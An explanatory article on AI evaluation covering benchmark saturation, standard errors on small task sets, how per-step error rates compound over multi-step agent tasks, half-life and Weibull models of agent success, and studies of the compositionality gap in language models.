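# Benchmark saturation and the scoring of multi-step tasks in AI evaluation

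## What a benchmark measures

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI models and compare their total scores. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text (including computer code and commands) in reply to a request. Some people call a single test an "evaluation" or "eval", while others use the word only for the whole activity of testing.

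AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores vary widely from one benchmark to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's new model in September 2026, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity), but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to do office work by operating a computer. Three months earlier, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of more than a thousand professional tasks, reported that models at the time fully passed, on average, fewer than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier.

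### One run from start to finish

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks for AI systems that work through a command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer. A task is a problem with a stated starting point and condition for success, and each Terminal-Bench task comes as a small folder of files. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), the folder contains a written instruction, a container (an isolated, disposable copy of a computer system in which the work takes place), test programs, and a reference solution that shows one way to complete the task.

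The instruction goes into the prompt, the text the model receives. A language model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Terminal-Bench comes with a scaffold named Terminus 2. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in the container and sends back the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. A model that acts over many turns like this is an agent. The glossary in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance on AI testing from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds that an agent works out for itself how to reach the goal. For example, an instruction to build an operating system from its source code specifies the end product but not the steps.

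The score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic stresses in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide for developers. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks, ran sixteen of its seventeen models with the Terminus 2 scaffold and the other, GPT-5.3 Codex, with a different one. A gap between GPT-5.3 Codex and the others could therefore come from the model, the scaffold or both.

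When the agent stops, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, the grader is the set of test programs, which inspect what the agent left in the container, not what it wrote about its work. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The grader should check whether the reservation is in the database. If no program can check the result, as with a research plan, a person can grade it, or a second model can grade it using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

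Each task counts as 1 (passed) or 0 (failed), and the average is the model's accuracy, or pass rate. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a testing ground for automated research. It reports a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an unmodified Terminus 2 on 36 of the 89 tasks, sampled to keep the mix of easy and hard tasks balanced. The agent solved 21 of the 36, a score of 58.33%.

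### Ceiling and standard error

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach on it. The ceiling is nominally 100%, but it can be lower because some tasks have flaws that make them impossible to pass, such as test programs that look for a file at a location the instruction never mentions. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them.

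The two decimals in 58.33% suggest more precision than 36 tasks can give. A different 36 tasks of the same sort would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. For tasks that count as 1 or 0, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of tasks. For the GPT-5.5 run, $s$ is 0.583 and $n$ is 36. Multiplying 0.583 by 0.417 gives 0.243, dividing by 36 gives 0.00675, and the square root is about 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so here it runs from about 42% to 74%. That is a wide range for a number with two decimals. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

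The formula breaks down when the score is perfect. If the agent had solved all 36 tasks, $1-s$ would be zero and so would the standard error, even though 36 successes wouldn't prove that the agent never fails. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows by simulation that the resulting intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks even when scores aren't extreme. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson score interval, which would run from about 90% to 100% for 36 successes out of 36.

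All of this also assumes, as Miller makes explicit, that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger, unwritten pool of similar tasks. The assumption fails if the model's training data contained the tasks or their solutions (contamination), because a score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones. Some people quote a score only to describe performance on the benchmark's own tasks, so they don't need the larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed.

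### Single steps, bundles and chains

So far, "task" has meant anything a grader can mark. From here on, a task's internal structure matters more than its subject.

In a single-step task, such as writing the command that lists every file changed today, the model gives one answer, the grader checks it, and nothing later depends on it. Early tests of command-line skill used single-step tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces these tests to NL2Bash, a 2018 benchmark for translating English requests into commands, and describes a progression since then from narrow single-skill tests to tests of complete jobs.

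A prompt can also contain several independent questions, such as the capital of Peru, the product of 17 and 6, and the French word for bread. The model has more to keep track of and might skip a question, but getting the capital wrong does not affect the multiplication. A model that answers two of the three correctly has given two usable answers.

A model might be told to find last year's sales in a spreadsheet, work out a 3% commission, and enter the amount on an invoice. If it picks up the wrong sales figure, the commission and the invoice will be wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect, because each step needs the result of the one before. This is a multi-step task, which researchers also call compositional. End-to-end success means completing the whole task correctly, with no partial credit.

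Multi-step tasks are common in ordinary work. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agent, ChatGPT Atlas, transferred some of the text to the first site but handled the footnotes badly. Ho counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use, so the agent failed, though it may have copied much of the text correctly. Newer agents have come out since, but the example still shows how a person who needs the work done would grade it.

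### Four passes and a failed job

A small invented example illustrates the central problem. An online shop charges 19% tax but should charge 21%, and the rate is in a settings file. The task is to find the file, read it, change the rate and run the shop's checking program to confirm that prices are correct.

A tester first writes four separate tests. In one, the model gets a list of file names and must pick the file that holds the tax rate. In another, it gets the contents of the file and must state the current rate. In the editing test, it gets the file and the exact new line to put in it. In the last, it must run the checking program and report the result. The model passes all four.

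The tester then gives the model the whole job. It finds the right file and correctly reads the stored value, 0.19, as 19%. But it replaces 0.19 with 21 instead of 0.21, because the instruction gave the new rate as 21%. The shop now adds a tax of 2,100%. The checking program reports an error, and the model passes on the report and stops, so its end-to-end success is zero.

The model can do each of these steps separately. The editing test, however, supplied the new line in the right format, which is the part the model got wrong in the full job. There, the model had to notice the format while reading the file and then use it while editing, and none of the four tests covers that. The tests also give the model no chance to recover from a mistake. A better agent would have reread the file after seeing the error message and finished the job.

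Tests for real coding agents also involve several steps. In a sample task from Anthropic's guide, an agent must fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The required actions include reading a file, editing it and running the tests. Anthropic warns that mistakes in this kind of work "can propagate and compound".

### What an average hides

Suppose the tester puts the four small tests and the full job into one suite and reports the average. The model passes the four small tests but fails the full job, which is to fix the tax rate, so it scores 80%. A shop owner could easily take that to mean the model fixes the tax rate four times out of five.

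Two models with different abilities can get the same overall score on a benchmark. Suppose a suite has 90 single-step tasks and 10 full jobs. One model passes all 90 single-step tasks and none of the jobs, while another passes 82 single-step tasks and 8 jobs. Both score 90%. The average weights each kind of task by its share of the suite, which often reflects what was easy to write and grade. The ADeLe Team, researchers who build ability profiles of AI models, object to overall scores for roughly this reason. They argue that an average over an arbitrary mix of items is a poor predictor of success on a new task, but grant that overall scores work for a specialised model whose test resembles its eventual use.

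Equal average scores can hide differences even between sets of short questions. NIST reports that a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to the next. Failures on the table questions therefore depend more on the particular question, and less on chance, than failures on the logic questions.

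Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The items the models met may have been disproportionately the easier ones. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because one model already produced an acceptable chart in a single try most of the time, and leaving out a task that a model does well lowers its average.

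Giving a separate figure for each kind of task removes some of the confusion. *Agents' Last Exam* reports a figure below 1% for its hardest tier alone, so successes on easier tasks cannot raise it.

### Ranking models and describing abilities

People use benchmark scores to rank models and to judge what a model can do. OpenAI's reported scores on OSWorld 2.0, for example, rank GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) above its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%). But a manager who wants an agent to update customer records needs to know how often the records will be correct, which a ranking doesn't measure.

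Miller, writing about ranking models, says that a single score "usually does not have any inherent meaning" and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. NAAIMES lists two purposes, ranking models and measuring what a model can do, and advises testers to decide which they have before they choose a benchmark. Its example of a question about ability is the risk that someone misuses a model for cyberattacks. The purpose affects how testers run the benchmark. The grader should be the same for every model in either case, but a tester who wants to know the most that a model can do may have to adjust the prompt to that model, because an unsuitable prompt reveals little about its abilities. The summary figure can also change, from the average for typical performance to the worst case for an assessment of risk.

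Each purpose also needs its own evidence, and validity is how well that evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of Epoch AI's workplace tests, again with six models. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them held the top places on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

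## How small error rates add up over many steps

Models that score well on tests can still fail at long jobs, partly because even a model that rarely makes a mistake on a single step has many chances to make one.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a job has $n$ steps and the model gets each step right with probability $p$. Suppose also that one mistake ruins the job, and that the steps are independent, which means that the result of one step doesn't change the chances on any other. The model then gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and all of them with probability

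$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

On a test of 100 single-step tasks, a model that succeeds on 98% of steps will miss about two, and a model that succeeds on 99.5% will miss one or none. Chance alone easily produces a gap of that size. Testers would have to give each model more than 400 tasks before the expected gap of 1.5 points reached 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Over a 50-step job, though, the 98% model succeeds 36% of the time and the 99.5% model 78%. The gap is this large because the 98% model's error rate is four times as high, so it averages one mistake in 50 steps, while the 99.5% model averages a quarter of one.

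| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Steps at which success is about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

To succeed with probability $s$ over $n$ steps, a model needs a success rate of $p = s^{1/n}$ on each step. A 50% chance over 100 steps requires $0.5^{1/100}$, or about 99.3% per step, and a 90% chance requires about 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length instead, so a model can complete up to about $n = \ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps with probability $s$. The last column of the table gives this length for $s = 0.5$. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

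*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline, and real agents depart from it in several ways.

### Mistakes that agents fix and mistakes that spread

An agent can notice a mistake and fix it, as the shop agent could have done by rereading the settings file after the error message. Let $e = 1 - p$ be the error rate and $r$ the share of errors that the agent fixes before they do harm. Only $e(1-r)$ of the steps then leave a lasting error, so

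$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - e(1-r))^n$$

If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps and fixes 80% of those errors, 0.4% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 50 steps is 82%, compared with 36% if it fixed none.

Real agents have fixed a smaller share of their errors than that. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. The agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. The desktop share ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the error rate is 2%, a recovery share of 54.8% gives 64% success over 50 steps, and a share of 32.8% gives 51%. Newer models may well do better. Small models can do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, recovered from only 18.74% of its wrong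 steps.

The results of Duan and colleagues also show where the corrected formula is too simple. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they fixed every marked error, 18.0% when they fixed only some, and 20.6% when they fixed none. Fixing some errors was no better than fixing none, as one would expect if one unrepaired error is enough to make a task fail. But the formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal, and about a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so some errors must be harmless. The formula also treats $n$ as fixed, although repairs add steps.

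Agents often have the information they need to catch an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't give a value for $r$.

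Errors can also cause more errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working material, and the agent treats it as correct in later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested a related effect with a deliberately easy task. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a supplied dictionary and added it to a running total. The experimenters rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors there were in the model's history, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and using a much larger model did not remove the effect. Qwen3 versions that reason at length before answering did not show it, so it may matter less for current models that work this way.

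In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, most of them small or old by now, on artificial tasks of increasing length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form $p^n$ fit the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But in the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A success curve can therefore look like $p^n$ even when the success rate per step isn't constant.

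### Easy jobs and hard jobs

The formula uses one value of $p$ for every job. Suppose a model instead gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its jobs and 96.1% on the other half. It would still score 98% on a single-step test with equal numbers of steps from both kinds of job. Over 50 steps, it succeeds on 95% of the easy jobs and 14% of the hard ones, an average of 54%, compared with 36% from $0.98^{50}$. The average is higher because the errors are concentrated in the hard jobs, where many of them occur after the job has already failed, and most easy jobs have no errors.

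This only helps if difficulty varies between jobs. If every job has 25 easy steps and 25 hard ones, the success rate is $0.999^{25} \times 0.961^{25}$, which is 36% again.

Difficulty varies between real jobs. METR, a research organisation, had GPT-5 repeatedly attempt software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

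### Planning and assembly

The calculations above assume the steps are already listed. In a real job, the agent has to decide what the steps are, put them in order, carry results from one to the next and assemble the final product. In a single-step test the model doesn't have to do any of this, so the tax-rate model could pass four tests without having to notice the format of the stored number.

If an agent gets the planning and assembly right with probability $a$, independently of the steps, it completes an $n$-step job with probability $a \times p^n$, where $p$ is the probability of getting each step right. Single-step scores don't measure $a$. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right but gets the planning and assembly right only 60% of the time will complete about 57% of 50-step jobs, and improving its steps further can add at most three points.

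A model can fail a long task even if its plan is sound. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out), and their running-total task supplied both the plan and the necessary knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Determining whether planning or execution caused a failure requires testing the same model on the parts of a task and on the whole.

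### A half-life for AI agents

Real jobs don't come with a step count. In 2025 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, where the minutes are those a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

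where $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. It would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two: with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

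The data came from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR summarises each model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It estimates the time horizon by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Ord drew half-life curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He did not run a formal test of fit and said that someone should.

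Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5)$, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the noise. But the METR paper gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times. Agents were failing on short tasks more often than the model predicts.

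The curve for people fits much worse. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant rate would leave them with about 0.4% at 12 hours, and they were still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for six hours, so the misfit is larger than he reported.)

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa})$, in which $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when $\kappa = 1$ and falls when $\kappa$ is below 1. The fitted $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

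He may have conceded too much. A curve that flattens over long tasks can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper. With the easy and hard jobs above, success falls from 100% to 54% over the first 50 steps but only to 46% over the next 50, because by then nearly all the hard jobs have failed. The failure rate seems to drop although it is constant within every job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such mixtures can produce any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ at or below 1, so Hamilton's fits cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

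Running each task several times can help to separate the explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long, because both are the square of the chance for one run at the original length. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, so the curve for both runs succeeding should match the single-run curve at double the length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the match should come at more than double the length, and if it rises, at less.

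Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older set of tasks, the match came at well under double the length, with a median of about 1.3 times, which points to a rising rate. In the newer set, the result was no longer clear for any strong model when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that carries on for longer, which can't be checked with METR's data. The apparent rise in the failure rate could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time.

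The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks should carry 15 times the risk. The half-life still works as a rule of thumb near the middle of the curve, but the evidence doesn't support it as a law of how agents fail.

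### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Some researchers reported "emergent abilities", such as adding four-digit numbers, that were missing from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The reports mattered for AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

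Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule can create an apparent leap in ability as models get larger. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens, or short pieces of text, and the grader accepts only an exact match. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, its accuracy on the whole answer is roughly $p^5$. Larger and larger models that get each token right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time would then score 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%. A model with 3% accuracy will often score zero on a short test, so the ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models.

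"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement instead. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The paper also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranked the right option highest and nothing otherwise.

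Critics have looked for jumps that remain under a finer measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer. Scores still rose sharply only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had dropped below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in the random seed of their training. The models fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though these included properties such as word length, which are not much like the abilities people test for.

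Scoring explains many jumps, though probably not all of them, and the arithmetic applies whenever a grader requires every part of an answer to be correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The jump is real for someone who needs the correct sum, because four right digits out of five are useless to them. The finer score is more useful to a forecaster because it starts rising before the jump.

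### Forecasting from step accuracy

Step accuracy can give early warning, but the raw score understates progress near the ceiling. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step gains only half a point on a single-step test, but under $p^n$ the longest task it can complete half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues point out that this length could keep doubling at a steady pace while gains in step accuracy shrink toward zero.

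The same sensitivity makes the forecast fragile. Suppose a model passes 98 of 100 single-step tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for its true step accuracy runs from about 93% to 99.4%, so its predicted success rate over 50 steps runs from 3% to 76%, before any allowance for recovery, uneven difficulty or planning. Those corrections can raise or lower the forecast, so $p^n$ is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the agent's actual success rate.

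An average step rate is also a poor basis for predicting success on long tasks. Mittal reports a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. Averaging projections across models and tasks with very different step rates could explain the gap, just as the mix of easy and hard jobs above succeeded more often than its average step rate would predict.

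It is safer to run agents on complete jobs of several lengths and fit a curve to the results, although the choice of curve matters at the extremes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared several curves and found that the Weibull and logistic ones predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. At high reliability, however, they give very different estimates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon, meaning the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

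## Experiments that compare parts with wholes

The $p^n$ baseline uses a model's accuracy on single steps to predict how often it should complete a whole task. Since 2022, researchers have checked such predictions by testing the same model on the parts of a task and then on the whole task, using trivia, arithmetic, school maths and puzzles. Most models do worse on the whole task than their results on the parts suggest, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on how a study defines mastery of a part.

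### The compositionality gap

A model may know that Justin Bieber was born in 1994 and that José María Olazábal won the Masters golf tournament in 1994. If someone asks it who won the Masters in the year of Bieber's birth, it may still name another golfer. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the model has to find one fact before it can look up the other. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, put such questions to GPT-3 models of several sizes, along with the two separate questions. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both parts right:

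$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both parts right and the whole wrong}}{\text{questions with both parts right}}$$

The gap was about 40% and did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew.

A model that never fails at combining facts can still show a gap above zero. Suppose it recalls each fact correctly in 90% of attempts, and its misses are random. A researcher asks about two facts separately, keeps the questions where both answers were right, and then asks the combined question. The model will recall both facts again only 81% of the time, so the gap will be 19%.

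In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the steps stay easy and only their number grows. Long multiplication, for example, consists of one-digit multiplications, additions and carries. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer. The same happened with logic puzzles as they got larger. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

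Partly correct answers were misleading in these tests. The models often got the first and last digits of a product right, but those digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers, so a model can produce them without doing the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues suggested that models of this type could be inherently limited on complex multi-step problems without extra help, such as planning software. Later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, make a fixed, general limit on combining steps look unlikely.

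Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chained pairs of problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-maths word problems. The first problem in one pair asks how many of 27 unicorns are females living in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem, which asks for the volume of Timothy's locker. Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches, a quarter of the volume of Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

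The researchers tested each model on 1,200 first problems, 1,200 second problems with X (the answer to the first problem) already filled in, and the 1,200 pairs. A model with accuracies $S_1$ and $S_2$ on the separate sets should solve a fraction $S_1 \times S_2$ of the pairs. Most models fell short of this product. Cheaper models scored close to more expensive models from the same family on the original problems, but their shortfall on the pairs was 2 to 12 times as large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but fewer than 60% of the school-maths pairs.

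Hosseini and colleagues looked for the cause of the lower accuracy on linked problems. Models did about as well on problems with changed numbers as on the originals, so memorised answers were probably not the cause. Putting an unrelated problem first did little harm to accuracy on the second, but accuracy dropped when the second problem needed the first one's result. Some models also made more mistakes on the first problem because another followed it, overlooking words such as "each" or "per month".

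Training on a benchmark can also widen the gap between accuracy on single problems and accuracy on pairs. When the researchers trained Gemma2 27B on GSM8K problems, its accuracy on both rose for the first 100 training steps. After that, its accuracy on single problems kept rising while its accuracy on pairs fell.

### Newer models and reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap on newer models using four kinds of two-step question, with 100 examples of each. One kind gives a book title and asks for the author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the author is John Boyne and the answer is 1971. Another kind asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite.

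In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model showed no improvement over the 70-billion-parameter model. Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, which answered immediately, had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which could first write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, had a gap of 18%. For DeepSeek, the gap fell from 41% for V3 to 31% for R1, the reasoning model. The two OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

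These figures come from checking each part once, so an unknown share of the gap may come from unreliable recall. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check on questions about dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. A question counted only if the model gave the right date for every event across several rewordings and also answered each sub-question correctly. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the sub-questions alone would have included. It lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable recall explained some, but far from all, of the failures.

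Three of the models in the study, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, knew the facts about equally well, scoring 88% to 90% on the test of stable recall. Yet on questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but a difference between none and nearly half is too large to attribute to chance. With six facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time. The type of question also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions that required stepping forward through events and 92.9% of those that required ranking them.

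Letting the models reason step by step cut the failures to between a third and a fifth. Most of the original failures therefore came from having to answer immediately, which current reasoning models don't have to do.

Step-by-step prompting does not always help. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), four models that take audio as input had to find the right segment of a recording, work out the question in it and answer it. Prompting them to follow these steps in order improved all four on factual questions, by 1.9 to 14.6 points, but lowered two models' accuracy on maths questions.

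Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B questions that each required two documents, along with those documents. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other gives the position, chief of protocol. The researchers translated the material into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese so they could also mix languages within one question.

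They report that compositional failures made up as much as 18% of the questions that the model got wrong in tests entirely in Chinese, and between 5% and 11% when the documents were in mixed languages. These percentages are not comparable with the compositionality gap of Press and colleagues, which counts only questions where the model got both parts right. Suppose a model gets both parts right on 20 of 100 questions, fails the combined question on 10 of those 20, and fails all of the other 80. Its compositionality gap is 50%, but only 10 of its 90 wrong answers, or 11%, count as compositional failures.

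Meng and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. In mixed-language tests with Chinese questions, the model got the first sub-question wrong in 33% of the cases where it got the combined question right. Khandelwal and Pavlick offer a possible reason. They looked for intermediate answers in the internal states of a small Llama model. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym was visible before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the researchers usually found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. A model can therefore answer a combined question correctly without going through the steps a researcher expects.

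Combining questions can make them easier. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), models did better on combined geography questions than on single ones. The combined questions joined several conditions, and models did not need one answer to find the next. Each extra condition may have helped to rule out wrong answers.

### Finding the step that fails

A gap between parts and whole does not show where the model went wrong. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a method that locates the failure by giving the model solved steps one at a time. The name stands for Scaffolded Task Design, where "scaffolded" refers to help with the problem, not to the software around a model.

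One GSM8K problem asks what Janet earns each day from selling eggs. Her ducks lay 16, she uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are to add the eggs she uses (7), subtract them from 16 (9), and multiply by the price ($18). If a model fails, the tester gives it the problem again with the addition done. If it still fails, the tester gives it the result of the subtraction too. A model that succeeds only with both results can do the multiplication, but it could not do the subtraction and the multiplication together.

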